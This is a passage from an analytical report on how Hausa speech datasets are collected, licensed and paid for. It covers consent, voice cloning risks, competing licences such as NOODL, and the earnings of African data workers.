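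The Nigerian part of African Next Voices is more relevant to Hausa than the South African part, but much less is known about how it worked. Marivate and colleagues name the non-profit Data Science Nigeria as its lead partner but describe only the South African procedure. The Nigerian team may have used a different platform and different rules.

Close supervision probably improves recordings, but it is unclear by how much, because none of these projects compared supervised and unsupervised speakers reading the same sentences. Emezue and colleagues compared 1,000 Hausa clips from NaijaVoices with 1,000 from Common Voice and found a wider range of sounds in the NaijaVoices clips. But mispronounced words also widen that range, so a wider range doesn't necessarily mean better recordings. WAXAL's partners rejected 5.1% of raw audio segments for noise, cut-off speech or failure to match the prompt.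 Emezue and colleagues report no rejection rate for NaijaVoices, which contains some obviously faulty files despite the facilitators.

### The Yaoundé camp and the case against Common Voice

About 70 people attended the camp in Yaoundé. Most were language teachers, translators and enthusiasts, and only three were professional linguists. The organisers wanted teams of two, ideally a man and a woman who spoke different dialects, and set each team a target of 10 hours of recorded and checked speech. The teams must have recruited others too, because the Duala recordings involved 13 contributors.

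Since two people have to check every clip on Common Voice, 10 hours of speech also required up to 20 hours of listening. The organisers paid the teams, but if a team missed the target during the camp, they withheld part of its money until it reached the target. In 30 days, the teams recorded and checked more than 300 hours of speech. After the last payments, contributions fell sharply or stopped in all 30 languages.

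Ngue Um and colleagues use this experience to criticise the usual Common Voice model. They borrow a distinction from crowdsourcing research between "fishing", which is inviting the public and hoping that useful people turn up, and "hunting", which is seeking out particular experts. In their view, fishing suits countries where nearly everyone reads their own language fluently. But most African schools teach mainly in English, French or Portuguese, so many people who speak an African language well have little practice in reading it.

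Their comparison, from October 2024, includes Hausa:

| Language | Recorded at the camp | Hours | Contributors | Average per contributor | Checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duala | yes | 11 | 13 | 51 minutes | 91% |
| Mbo | yes | 11 | 12 | 55 minutes | 91% |
| Hausa | no | 13 | 50 | 16 minutes | 39% |
| Yoruba | no | 7 | 123 | 3 minutes | 72% |

Hausa has tens of millions more speakers than Duala, yet it had barely more speech on the site, and volunteers had checked much less of it. The number of speakers does not explain the difference. Payment might explain it, but the camp teams also differed from the Hausa volunteers in that the organisers had selected them for literacy, brought many of them together and supervised their progress.

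Payment seems to have been only part of the explanation. The teams worked much faster during the six-day camp than in the following month, although many still had money to earn. Ngue Um and colleagues attribute the slowdown to everyday distractions and poor access to internet and electricity at home. Under Digital Umuganda's leadership, Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, has also become the third-largest language on Common Voice, behind English and Catalan. Mozilla's *New report how to build community driven data sets in East Africa* describes organised communities for Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda, with coordinators and donor support. Hausa on Common Voice appears to have lacked a comparable organiser.

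The camp, which Mozilla funded, also means that some Common Voice data comes from paid work.

### Who can take part

Most Hausa projects ask people to read aloud, which excludes anyone who cannot read Hausa. CLEAR Global's *Complaint and feedback mechanisms* describes literacy in northeast Nigeria as low, particularly among women and older people. A speech recogniser trained on read speech will have few recordings of them, although they would benefit most from voice services. Picture prompts would help include them, but the largest public Hausa corpora do not use them.

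The speakers are also mostly young, whatever the recruitment method. In the South African dataset, people aged 18 to 29 recorded about two thirds of the clips, and people aged 60 or over recorded fewer than 1 in 200. The NaijaVoices speakers are, if anything, younger, even though facilitators who know their communities might be expected to reach older people more easily than digital recruitment campaigns do.

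Phones and data are another barrier. CLEAR Global's *Identifying contributor profiles* lists basic digital literacy among the qualities it looked for, and the team recruited mostly people who had already translated for the organisation. MIT Solve's *Language Data Collection for Marginalized Language Communities*, which describes CLEAR Global's plan before the pilot, puts this pool at over 400 Hausa speakers and 200 Kanuri speakers. Volunteer translators tend to be better educated than their neighbours, so the pool was convenient but hardly typical. Teachers and leaders of language groups helped recruit others, and training people who were new to digital tools took extra time.

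Uploading an hour of uncompressed single-channel sound at the quality the South African project required takes about 350 megabytes of mobile data. CLEAR Global's *Approaches to community engagement* reports that giving contributors mobile data increased participation, but gives no figures. The offline version of the NaijaVoices procedure was another workaround. Home recording also requires a quiet room, and the South African identity checks would have excluded people without documents.

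The effect of insecurity is harder to measure. Northeast Nigeria has had an armed insurgency since 2009, and armed gangs have made travel dangerous in much of the northwest. Recording on an app spares speakers the trip to a studio, but the NaijaVoices method depended on facilitators who could travel. Although NaijaVoices covered every region, its public data gives only the speakers' age group and gender. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether any speakers came from towns under attack or camps for displaced people, or whether nearly all the northern speakers lived in safer cities.

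### What the projects disclose about payment

All of these projects disclose something about rewards, but none gives an amount that a contributor received.

| Project | What the organisers disclose | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
| NaijaVoices | they hired the facilitators | whether writers and speakers got paid |
| TWB Voice pilot | points, certificates, mobile data, and money above certain thresholds | the thresholds and the sums |
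| WAXAL | transcribers earned "well above" the local hourly average | the rate |
| African Next Voices, South Africa | contributors' pay varied by language | the rates |
| Yaoundé camp | teams got paid, with part held back until they reached 10 hours | the sums |

The biggest gap is that NaijaVoices' organisers don't say whether the 105 or so people who each recorded 6,000 sentences received anything. They describe a relationship in which communities benefit from giving their data, and the term "voice donor" suggests a gift. The ethics section of the WAXAL paper covers pay for transcribers but not for the people who described the pictures.

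CLEAR Global relied heavily on recognition, using leaderboards, recording marathons and, according to CLEAR Global's *Recognition*, public praise for top contributors as "Voice Stars". CLEAR Global's *Strategies to keep people involved* also presents promotion from recording to checking as a motive to continue. Promoted contributors took on more responsibility, but the organisation does not say whether they also earned more.

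Translators without Borders has a general volunteer scheme, separate from its scheme for voice recording. Under its *Community recognition program*, volunteers get one point for each word recorded and half a point for each word transcribed. Speakers of Hausa, Kanuri, Shuwa Arabic and some other languages can also receive money, which the organisation says helps with the cost of getting online and is not payment for services.

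It justifies the lower rate for transcription on the grounds that transcribing should take less time than recording. That seems wrong for ordinary conversation, where a transcriber would do several times the speaker's work for half as many points.

### Cost per recorded hour

DeRenzi, Dixon and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Voice Data for Automatic Speech Recognition in African Languages*, cite a "true cost" of more than $600,000 for NaijaVoices, from the project's own membership page. They assume that each of the three languages cost the same and arrive at about $345 per hour of Hausa. This implies 579 hours, the amount of real Hausa speech they had for training. Using the published total of 605 hours instead gives about $330 per hour.

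The same $600,000 divided by 1.9 million recordings comes to 31 cents per recorded sentence, or about $75 for a phase 1 speaker's 240 sentences. That $75 also had to cover the writers, reviewers, facilitators and software, so any payments to speakers were probably small.

DeRenzi and colleagues, some of whom work at CLEAR Global, give a lower estimate, with human recordings costing more than $100 to $150 per hour in the best case. The figures may differ partly because they include different costs. NaijaVoices paid for a great deal of original writing and close supervision, while DeRenzi and colleagues leave out fixed costs, such as building a recording platform, when they compare human with synthetic speech.

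Fixed costs can be large for a small project. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, a US charity, funded the TWB Voice platform and its first datasets, according to CLEAR Global's *Acknowledgements*. Philanthropy News Digest's *McGovern Foundation awards $73.5 million for human-centered AI* lists a 2024 grant of $364,000 to CLEAR Global for voice-powered communication. It is unclear whether this grant paid for the pilot. If it did, and the pilot used all of it, the pilot's 145 hours of recordings cost about $2,500 each. At $150 an hour, the recordings would account for only 6% of the money, and most of the rest would have gone on a platform and staff that later projects can use.

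DeRenzi and colleagues consider human recording too expensive to cover the many African languages that still lack speech technology. The cost for Hausa alone is modest, as another 605 hours at the NaijaVoices rate would cost about $200,000. But Africa has some 2,300 languages, and most speech recognisers need several hundred hours of recordings. Recording 300 hours in every language would cost about $70 million to $100 million by the best-case estimate, and nearly $240 million at DeRenzi and colleagues' figure for NaijaVoices. For comparison, a group of development funders recently announced just over $100 million for AI of all kinds, including satellite imagery.

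This is why DeRenzi and colleagues tried synthetic speech, which they produced for less than 1% of the cost of real recordings. A language model wrote the sentences and a speech synthesiser read them out. Linguists still had to rate 1,200 of the generated sentences in most of the languages, and two native speakers per language judged samples of the audio. The synthetic voices were themselves made from recordings of men reading the Bible.

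## Who owns the recordings

Copyright in a recording usually belongs to the person or organisation that arranged for it to be made, who can license it to others. The speaker has separate rights over their personal data and, in some countries, over commercial use of their voice. A dataset licence deals mainly with copyright. The speaker's agreement is in a consent form, which developers who download the dataset rarely see.

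### What the licences allow

Most public Hausa corpora use Creative Commons licences. With CC0, the owner gives up all rights. CC BY allows any use, including commercial use, as long as the user credits the source. Licences marked NC (non-commercial) rule out commercial use, and those marked SA (share-alike) require anyone who publishes an adapted version to use the same licence.

The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence (NOODL) has different terms for users in rich countries and users elsewhere. The legal scholars Okorie and Omino developed it in 2024 with African dataset creators, according to their paper *Addressing Inequitable Openness in Licences for Sharing African Data and Datasets* (2025).

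| Hausa dataset | Terms | Foreign company selling a product | Nigerian start-up selling a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Voice | CC0 | free to use, no credit needed | same |
| WAXAL, synthesis part | CC BY 4.0 | free to use with credit | same |
| NaijaVoices | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | needs permission | same |
| TWB Voice | CC BY-NC 4.0 plus access terms | needs permission, must act on deletion requests | same |
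| Hausa-TTS-Dataset | NOODL 1.0 plus extra restrictions | needs permission, must provide a benefit first | needs permission |

About 675 of the roughly 850 public hours are in datasets that companies cannot use commercially without permission. Companies are free to use BibleTTS, FLEURS, Common Voice and the Hausa part of WAXAL, but these total only about 125 hours, 87 of them from one person reading the Bible. Nearly all the rest is in the 47-hour Nile University corpus, and a company would have to check its terms first.

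Mozilla Common Voice releases its Hausa dataset under CC0, which on its own would let anyone publish copies, but Mozilla also forbids users to re-host or re-share the dataset or to try to identify speakers. These conditions can bind a person who accepts them when downloading, but probably not someone who gets a copy elsewhere. Mozilla may want to keep the dataset in one place so that it can remove a recording from later versions if the speaker asks.

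In WAXAL, the African partners own the data they collected, as both Google and Diack and colleagues emphasise. But under CC BY, ownership gives them little control over published recordings. They cannot charge Google or anyone else for using the recordings, and because the licence is irrevocable, they cannot change the terms for people who already have a copy. They keep the right to be credited, and they can build their own products or offer the same material on other terms.

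For NaijaVoices, Emezue and colleagues name the licence but give no further conditions. NaijaVoices' *Speech Data Collection for The Nupe Language* (2025) gives more detail for a small collection in Nupe, another Nigerian language. Commercial users of that collection need a waiver, and nobody may clone a speaker's voice, try to identify speakers, use the data for surveillance or political propaganda, or sell a substantially similar dataset. The Hausa data may or may not have the same conditions.

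The Institute of African Digital Humanities released its Hausa-TTS-Dataset under NOODL in April 2026. NOODL alone would let a Nigerian company use the recordings commercially for free, but the Institute restricts them to research and requires explicit permission for commercial use. This removes most of the advantage the licence gives local firms. The Institute also forbids generative AI, voice cloning and modification of the data, even though it offers the dataset for training speech synthesisers, which generate audio in the speaker's voice. A careful developer would have to ask the Institute which uses it allows.

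It is unclear how far such terms bind an AI company. Okorie and Omino acknowledge a long-running debate over whether anyone has property rights in such datasets. They also note that "non-commercial" is ambiguous and that licensors find it hard to prove damages. Creative Commons terms apply only where the law would otherwise require permission, and countries differ on whether training a model requires it. A licensor would also struggle to show that a speech recogniser was trained on a particular corpus.

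### Open or reciprocal release

Supporters of open release argue that data in African languages is too scarce to restrict. Diack and colleagues call the shortage of large, high-quality, permissively licensed corpora the main obstacle to speech technology in these languages. Marivate and colleagues, who chose CC BY 4.0 for the South African part of African Next Voices, add that researchers in poorer countries often struggle to access restricted datasets. Standard licences also let a small team use data without negotiating with each owner.

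Okorie and Omino accept that standard licences are clear and convenient, but they object that identical terms produce unequal results when users have unequal resources. A large company has the engineers, computing power and money to turn an open corpus into a product quickly. A start-up in Kano has the same legal rights but may be unable to pay for the computing.

Tarkowski (2026), in *NOODL An experiment in equitable data licensing*, an analysis commissioned by the Mozilla Foundation, adds that the richer company will probably also reach the market first. By the time the local firm has a product, its potential customers may already be using someone else's. This could well happen in Hausa, but neither work measures how often open data has had this effect. Okorie and Omino rely partly on vignettes drawn from discussions with African data owners. In one, the laptop of a woman making educational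 videos in Setswana keeps "correcting" her words into English. Such vignettes help explain a problem but cannot show how common it is.

However, someone in Zinder who cannot read benefits from a good Hausa voice assistant whether a company in California or in Kano built it. The case for reciprocity is therefore stronger on who earns the profits and who decides what to build than on who gets to use the technology.

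The NOODL licence is meant to keep data open while requiring more from users in richer countries. Users in countries that the World Bank does not classify as high-income get terms similar to CC BY-SA. Users in high-income countries must first provide a benefit that the dataset's owner chooses, such as money, access to computing, training or a role in developing the system. The licence has no general ban on commercial use. At the time of Tarkowski's analysis, Chinese companies did not have to provide a benefit, although China has some of the world's largest AI developers.

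According to CIPIT, the law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Kenya where Omino works, NOODL also requires users in developing countries to keep the data within developing countries. This could be awkward for a Nigerian start-up that trains its models on rented servers in Europe or the United States.

Some advocates of openness objected that NOODL would close off a shared resource. Omino replied that communities do want to share, but that "the way open is existing right now is actually harming them". Tarkowski supports NOODL, arguing that making companies contact the people behind the data makes those people visible. This contact also means more work for both sides, and Tarkowski acknowledges that it is unclear how a community would enforce the terms.

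The only dataset Tarkowski counts under NOODL is a speech corpus in Dholuo, a Kenyan language. People involved in creating the data chose its licence in workshops. The Hausa-TTS-Dataset also uses NOODL, so there are at least two. The Institute does not say whether the speaker in the Hausa recordings had any part in choosing the licence, or what benefit it expects from users in rich countries.

### Lelapa AI's alternative

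Lelapa AI, a South African company, disagreed with how NOODL divided countries, because power also differs greatly between developing countries. It created its own licence, which *The Esethu Framework* (Rajab, Aremu and colleagues, 2025) tested on 10 hours of isiXhosa speech from eight speakers. Researchers can use the recordings under CC BY-NC-SA. Commercial users need a separate agreement and must pay a fee, which Lelapa AI waives for African companies. All proceeds must go towards creating more African-language data.

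The speakers received what Rajab and colleagues call a fair rate, but the published extracts of the commercial agreement give them no share of later fees. They would benefit directly only if the project hired them to record again.

Rajab and colleagues project that reinvested fees could expand the dataset from 10 hours to 893 in a year, but their stated assumptions do not support this. Monthly fees start at 1% of the cost of creating the dataset and grow by 20% a quarter. If the cost per hour stays the same, the first month's fees would pay for six minutes of new speech, and a year's fees would pay for about 1.6 hours. The model could still work with many more customers or much higher fees, but Rajab and colleagues report no actual sales.

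The term "African company" is also hard to define. Lelapa AI counts a company as African if it is registered and headquartered in an African country, or if it operates elsewhere but its largest shareholding is African. Nigerian start-ups often register a parent company in the United States to attract investors. If foreign investors then hold the largest stake, a company with Nigerian founders, staff and customers might have to pay.

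### Who loses from restrictions

Restrictive terms can hurt the firms they are meant to protect. NaijaVoices' non-commercial licence applies equally to Google and to a two-person start-up in Kano. Google could afford to record a corpus of the same size, but the start-up probably could not. Unless waivers are quick and cheap, a blanket ban on commercial use is likely to hold back the start-up more than Google. NaijaVoices invites requests for waivers in its Nupe terms but gives no price.

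Rajab and colleagues warn that paywalls can restrict opportunities within African language technology, so they exempt African firms from the fee. This is better for a Nigerian start-up than a licence like that of NaijaVoices. But the start-up still has to apply, prove that it qualifies and sign an agreement, whereas under CC BY it could use the data the same day.

Some data may never be released without licences that its creators trust. Rajab and colleagues cite a collection of more than 5,000 sentences in Oshindonga, a language of Namibia and Angola, with English translations. Its creators could not release it because they found no African-centred licence that would benefit the people who made it. In such a case, even a restrictive licence would give local firms more data than they have now.

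The two camps overlap. Okorie, who co-designed NOODL, also helped create the South African corpus released under CC BY. Marivate, who led that corpus, co-founded Lelapa AI and helped write the Esethu paper. Marivate and colleagues wanted their own dataset to be open, but they write that standard licences can undermine community ownership.

Funders also influence the choice of licence. Tarkowski reports Okorie's view that funders of African datasets typically require CC0 and should be less prescriptive. Creative Commons reports that funders often require CC BY or CC0, which leaves little room for licences like NOODL. NaijaVoices, the largest Hausa dataset, is an exception. The Lacuna Fund, which finances machine-learning datasets, paid for it, but the dataset's organisers released it for non-commercial use only. TWB Voice also had charitable funding and has a non-commercial licence. Some funders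 evidently accept restrictions, so dataset creators may have more room to negotiate than they think. Okorie found at a workshop that many language-technology researchers were using open licences without fully understanding them.

### Consent and withdrawal

TWB Voice has the clearest published consent procedure of the Hausa projects. According to CLEAR Global's *7.3 Informed consent*, contributors accept the platform's general terms when they register, and then a separate consent form for voice recording. The form explains how the project will use and check their recordings and how they can withdraw consent. They can later ask CLEAR Global to delete their data or tell them about downloads, and can complain if the organisation breaches their rights under the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law.

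CLEAR Global shares the duty of deleting recordings after publication with the people who download them. Under the terms in *TWB Voice Dataset v1.0*, anyone who downloads the corpus becomes a data controller, meaning they are legally responsible for how they handle the personal data. CLEAR Global notifies registered downloaders of deletion requests, and they must remove the recordings from their own copies and from any datasets they have passed on. This is an advantage over an ordinary open release, where nobody knows who has copies. However, it depends on downloaders keeping to the terms, which CLEAR Global would find hard to check.

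Contributors may also be surprised by what becomes public. CLEAR Global's *7.4 Downloading data for publishing* explains that the project publishes rejected and unchecked recordings as well as approved ones, in separate groups. It lists year of birth, country, gender, education and language variety among the published details, although the dataset's description gives age bands instead of birth years. With only 135 contributors across three languages, an acquaintance could recognise someone from their birth year and the other details.

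Deleting a recording does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. All the recordings shape the model together, so a developer cannot find and delete one speaker's contribution. The reliable solution is to retrain the model without that speaker's recordings, which can be expensive. Researchers are developing cheaper approximate methods, known as machine unlearning. CLEAR Global's deletion terms cover copies of the data but do not mention trained models.

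The effect of a speaker withdrawing their recordings depends on the model. The average Hausa speaker in NaijaVoices contributed about 19 minutes out of 605 hours, so a recogniser trained without them would perform almost identically. But if a synthetic voice is based on one person and that person withdraws, the developer would have to abandon the whole voice. Anyone recording a single speaker for synthesis should therefore agree with them in advance on what happens if the speaker changes their mind.

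Nigeria's Data Protection Act of 2023 applies to information about a directly or indirectly identifiable person. A recognisable voice would normally qualify, even if the file doesn't name the speaker. The Act can also apply to foreign companies that process the data of people in Nigeria. People can withdraw their consent, but this does not make earlier processing unlawful, so a company could argue that it trained its model legally before the speaker withdrew consent. Whether it could keep using the model is less clear, and may depend on whether anyone can extract personal data from it.

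### Children's voices

Children aged 6 to 17 make up 25.7% of NaijaVoices speakers, or about 1,400 people across the three languages. The facilitators had training in informed consent, but Emezue and colleagues do not mention consent from parents or guardians.

The facilitators may well have asked parents, especially since they worked in their own communities, but the paper should have said so. The 2023 Act generally requires a parent's or guardian's consent when a project relies on consent to process the data of someone under 18. A six-year-old cannot judge what it means to have their voice in a dataset that strangers can download for years. Because these speakers are grouped in a single age band, readers also cannot tell how many were young children and how many were nearly adults.

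There are good reasons to record children. Their voices differ from adults', and they could use Hausa software to learn to read. The organisers could remove most of the doubt by publishing their consent form and explaining who signed it for minors. TWB Voice avoided the problem by recording only adults.

### Voice cloning

Current software can imitate a voice from a short sample, so even the 14 minutes that a typical NaijaVoices speaker recorded could be enough. Removing names does little to prevent this. The speakers who recorded nearly six hours each are particularly exposed, as are the people who recorded in studios for speech synthesis.

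Rules on voice cloning vary. The Institute of African Digital Humanities forbids it, and CLEAR Global tells users of its *TWB Voice Hausa TTS Dataset 1.0* (2024) not to create speech that could impersonate the speaker. Marivate and colleagues add an ethical statement against cloning to their South African corpus. But the corpus's CC BY licence allows adaptation for any purpose, so the statement may have little legal force.

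WAXAL's CC BY licence does not prohibit voice cloning either. Diack and colleagues write that all the voice actors agreed to release under a permissive licence. They say the actors' rights are balanced against the benefit to the community, and that "enabling technology outweighs unforeseen risks". This is a weak justification, because nobody can weigh risks they have not foreseen, and the eight Hausa actors would bear most of them. Sharma, Zhou and Berisha (2025) interviewed 20 professional voice actors about such risks, and argue in *PRAC3 (Privacy, Reputation, Accountability, Consent, Credit, Compensation)* that consent, credit and payment do not sufficiently protect people whose voices others can use out of context and beyond their control.

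Commercial projects can ask for very broad permission. TELUS Digital's *Audio Data Collection & Transcription*, a 2025 job advertisement, sought adult speakers of Nigerian English, not Hausa, to record and transcribe two clips of about 30 seconds each, one of them emotional. The job paid $13.50, and applicants had to accept that the client could use their recordings in "public-facing applications or services". The advertisement does not name the client, specify where the recordings might be published, or mention any right to have them deleted. Applicants may have received fuller terms later.

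## What the work pays

Companies recruiting Hausa speakers for AI work advertise several dollars an hour, many times the Nigerian minimum wage. In surveys, data workers in Kenya and Egypt report earning closer to one dollar an hour. The surveys cover other languages and mostly other tasks, which explains part of the gap. Unpaid time, scarce work and restrictions on who can register probably explain some of the rest.

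### Advertised rates for Hausa speakers

*Hausa Speakers*, an advertisement from the data company Productive Playhouse, offers $8 an hour for testing AI chatbots in voice mode. The tester opens a conversation in Hausa with a set prompt, steers it towards a set goal, then rates it in English. Applicants need expert Nigerian Hausa, good English, their own smartphone and laptop, and an account on the freelancing website Upwork. US citizens and residents cannot apply.

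Meridial Marketplace's *Hausa Language Specialist* advertisement offers $8 to $65 an hour for reviewing and correcting AI-written Hausa. Applicants should have experience in a field such as translation, linguistics or language teaching. The company sets the exact rate based on each applicant's experience, expertise and location, so a translator in Kano cannot tell from the advertisement whether to expect $10 or $50.

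Transcribers get a different kind of offer. Audio Bee's *African Language Transcription Project* pays $37 per audio hour for ten African languages, including Hausa. An audio hour is an hour of recording. If it takes T hours to transcribe, the pay per hour of work is:

37 / T

A transcriber would earn $9.25 an hour if each hour of audio took four hours of work, about $6.20 if it took six, and $3.70 if it took ten.

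Audio Bee doesn't give a value for T, and nobody seems to have published a measured one for Hausa. T probably varies a great deal. The job includes segmenting and annotating the audio as well as typing the words. Noise, several people talking at once, switches into English and a keyboard without the hooked letters would all slow the work down, while a good automatic draft could speed it up. Applicants can measure their own T by transcribing a ten-minute sample. If it takes an hour, T is 6.

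The work may also run out quickly. Audio Bee posted the job on a Kenyan freelancing site with a budget of 20,000 to 50,000 Kenyan shillings, or roughly $150 to $385. If that is the budget for one transcriber, it covers four to ten hours of audio. At six hours of work per hour of audio, the job would last 25 to 62 hours.

### Comparison with Nigerian wages

Nigeria's minimum wage is ₦70,000 a month. President Bola Tinubu raised it from ₦30,000 in July 2024, according to allAfrica's June news report *Nigeria* (2026). *Naira appreciates to N1,395/$ in parallel market* (Adegbesan, 2026) gives an official exchange rate of ₦1,322.5 to the dollar in early September. At that rate, the minimum wage is about $53 a month, or 31 cents an hour for a 40-hour week.

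Union leaders want at least ₦500,000, or about $380, according to allAfrica's August report *Nigeria* (2026). This is a bargaining demand, so a living-wage estimate based on local costs of food, rent, transport and other basics would be a better guide to what a worker needs. That estimate would differ between Kano and Lagos. The demand is still a useful second benchmark, because few Nigerians would consider ₦70,000 enough to live on.

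| Work | Pay per hour | Hours to earn ₦70,000 | Hours to earn ₦500,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language specialist, top of the range | $65 | under 1 | 6 |
| Voice-assistant testing | $8 | 7 | 47 |
| Transcription, T = 6 | $6.20 | 9 | 61 |
| Transcription, T = 10 | $3.70 | 14 | 102 |

Even the lowest rate in the table is about 12 times the minimum wage. Pay would fall to that level only if a transcriber spent about 120 hours on each hour of audio. Someone who transcribed for 25 hours a week all year, at the slower speed, could earn ₦500,000 a month. But that many hours are hard to get, and freelancers, unlike employees on the minimum wage, earn nothing between projects.

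Nigeria's minimum wage may soon rise. EconoTimes' *Nigeria's NLC Pushes for Wage Talks Before Two-Week Ultimatum Ends* (2026) reports that the labour minister puts the next review at 1 June 2027, but union leaders argue that the current wage expired in July 2026. Leadership's *Nigeria* (2026) reports that in October the government agreed to pay public-service workers an extra ₦70,000 a month for transport for six months, which would double the income of those on the minimum wage. On 23 November, according to Vanguard's *Nigeria* (2026), the Nigeria Labour Congress was still urging the government to pay the allowance and set up the council to negotiate the new wage. Freelancers who work for foreign platforms would get neither the allowance nor the higher minimum.

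### Why advertisements overstate earnings

An advertised rate applies only to work that the client assigns and accepts. The pay for each hour a worker actually spends is:

actual hourly pay = (advertised rate × accepted hours) / (accepted hours + rejected hours + unpaid hours)

Unpaid hours include qualification tests, training, searching for tasks and waiting for them to appear. Productive Playhouse wants applicants to complete its onboarding before a project starts, and it guarantees no minimum number of hours. If onboarding took three unpaid hours and the client rejected one hour of work, a tester with four accepted hours at $8 would earn $32 for eight hours, or $4 an hour. With 40 accepted hours, the same losses would reduce the rate only to about $7.30. If the project never started, the tester would earn nothing for the onboarding.

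Short projects therefore pay worse than long ones at the same advertised rate. This matters for Hausa because a company testing a voice assistant in dozens of languages may need only a few days of work in each.

Ephantus Kanyugi, a Kenyan data labeller, told Arets in *Data Labelers Association speaks up for invisible workers* that workers went unpaid when clients rejected their work. On Remotasks, a crowdwork platform owned by the US company Scale AI, a client could reject a whole task because the worker had labelled one image incorrectly or taken too long. In another case, a client offered £10 for a set of 12 photos or videos of children, then refused to pay for any of them after judging one unsuitable.

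All-or-nothing payment makes small error rates expensive. If a client rejects 5% of items at random, a worker paid per item loses 5% of their pay. If the client instead pays for sets of 12 and rejects any set with at least one bad item, the worker loses 46% on average. A Hausa transcriber could lose the pay for a whole set over one spelling that competent writers disagree on.

Waiting is harder to measure because workers may do other things between tasks. *From Double to Triple Burden* (Mushro, 2025) describes a Venezuelan mother who logs in to Remotasks at four in the morning. If she is even 15 minutes late, other workers may have taken all the tasks. She then keeps checking the website while she looks after her child and her mother. Mushro also surveyed 30 data annotators in Latin America, and half said they received payment only sometimes or infrequently. The sample is very small, and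 Mushro, who works for an annotation company, found respondents partly by asking participants to pass the survey on. The survey shows that such problems occur but gives little idea of how common they are.

Freelancers also have to pay costs that an employer would cover in an office. Both advertisements with hourly rates require workers to use their own equipment, and Meridial Marketplace also asks for a stable internet connection, which frequent power cuts make expensive in much of Nigeria. Upwork normally takes a commission, so the tester may receive less than the $8 rate.

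Before he joined Remotasks, Kanyugi did office work on contract for the outsourcing firm CloudFactory. He earned about $180 a month and spent about $80 of it on travel.

### Access from Nigeria

Many Nigerians cannot register for the better-paid platforms. Okeke (2026) reports in *Nigeria's AI Training Workers Are Being Locked Out* that Outlier, another Scale AI platform, rejects Nigerian phone numbers at sign-up. DataAnnotation.tech advertises $20 an hour for general AI work but recruits mainly in the United States. TELUS Digital offers jobs in Nigeria, but workers there told Okeke that it rarely gives them its better-paid projects.

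Some Nigerians get around the restrictions with a foreign SIM card and a VPN, which makes them appear to be in another country. Others use accounts registered abroad. According to Okeke, people in several African countries buy and sell American, Canadian and Philippine accounts in WhatsApp groups. The trade covers Outlier and two other platforms, CrowdGen and Echolabs.

Okeke names no workers and gives no prices or account numbers, so the article is weak evidence of how large this trade is. But the incentive is clear when platforms set pay by location, as Meridial Marketplace openly does. One Egyptian worker complained to researchers that a task worth $20 in Egypt would pay $450 overseas. That is one person's estimate, but Mushro also writes that Spanish recordings from Spain can earn more than three times as much as recordings from Latin America. Buyers of those recordings may want a particular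 accent. Accent would not explain higher pay for correcting the same Hausa sentence in London than in Kano, which is probably because people in London would refuse to do it for $8.

Buying an account from someone else breaks the platform's rules, and the buyer may lose the account and any unpaid earnings if the platform notices. The original owner may also control the phone number or bank details. Bought accounts also cause problems for developers, because the platform's records misstate who did the work and where. If a man in Kaduna records Hausa from an account registered to a woman in Canada, the corpus may list the wrong gender and country.

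Okeke also reports that Outlier offers a limited amount of work in Hausa and Yoruba. If the platform really blocks Nigerian numbers, it is unclear who does this work. Some workers may live in Niger, Ghana or Europe or use foreign accounts, and Outlier may make exceptions for language projects. By contrast, Productive Playhouse's $8 job is closed to Hausa speakers in the United States.

### What data workers say they earn

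In three recent surveys, two in Kenya and one in Egypt, data workers answered questions about their pay. None of the surveys sampled people who record, transcribe or check Hausa speech.

WageIndicator, a foundation that collects wage data, and the Data Labelers Association, a Kenyan workers' group, carried out the smallest study. *Life After Meta* (2026) gives preliminary results from 57 people. Women earned an average of 21,850 shillings (about $170) from their main platform or employer in the previous month, and men earned 26,107 (about $200). These figures are not adjusted for hours worked.

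After adjusting for hours, WageIndicator found that 94% of women and 72% of men earned at least the Kenyan minimum wage for similar jobs. Very long hours could explain why men earned more in total but were less likely to reach the hourly minimum. Some men reported 229 paid hours in a month, or about 53 a week. But the sample is so small that five or six people could account for most of the difference.

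WageIndicator also compared earnings with its Living Tariff, the amount a self-employed person must charge to cover living costs and work costs such as insurance and internet access. Only about two in ten men reached it, and no women did. Women also did an average of 20 hours of unpaid work a month. For a woman with 150 paid hours a month, that would reduce her actual hourly pay by about 12%. Unpaid time alone is therefore far too small to explain a drop from $8 in an advertisement to $1 in a survey.

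In the larger Kenyan survey, Wilson, Mair and colleagues (2026), in *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI*, received 134 responses in December 2025. They asked people to choose a range for their usual monthly pay before tax:

| Monthly pay | Respondents |
|---|---|
| under $50 | 15 |
| $50–100 | 12 |
| $100–200 | 35 |
| $200–300 | 42 |
| $300–400 | 17 |
| $400–500 | 12 |
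| over $500 | 1 |

More than three quarters of the workers earned less than $300 a month, whereas Wilson and colleagues put the national average at $540. Few worked only an hour or two a day. Just over half worked more than 40 hours a week, and the most common answer was 40 to 60. Someone in the middle of the most common ranges for pay and hours, earning $250 a month for a 50-hour week, would make about $1.15 an hour.

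Some answers in this survey are doubtful. Wilson and colleagues asked whether people had worked for large technology companies directly, not through an outsourcing firm or platform, and 51 of the 134 chose OpenAI. Many of them had probably worked on OpenAI projects through another company. This doesn't affect the pay figures, but it suggests that some people read the questions quickly.

The Egyptian survey is the largest and covers only crowdwork platforms, not a mix of platforms and offices. For *Data Work in Egypt*, Raymond, Neveux and colleagues (2025) collected 639 complete responses in 2024 from workers on Microworkers and Clickworker. Respondents earned an average of $58.76 a month from platforms, less than half the Egyptian minimum wage of about $147. But they worked on the platforms for only about 12 hours a week, and nearly half had another job. Their hourly pay averaged $1.22, slightly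 more than the $1.01 average the paper gives for Egypt as a whole.

Earnings varied widely around the average. Nearly half of workers had earned less than $30 in the previous month, while about 4% had earned more than $300. Each worker's pay also varied a lot from month to month. Raymond and colleagues grouped respondents by how much their earnings had fluctuated over three months, and the group with the most extreme fluctuations was the largest. They counted missing months as zero, which could exaggerate the fluctuations if some people skipped the question. Despite the unstable pay, about three quarters of respondents said they depended on platform income to pay their bills.

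Workers also had trouble withdrawing their pay. One worker said Clickworker held payments for 39 days before sending them to PayPal, and he then had to wait until the start of the next month for the money to reach his card. He had to use a post-office card because the banks he contacted did not work with PayPal. As many as 120 respondents had used unofficial intermediaries in the United Arab Emirates to receive their pay.

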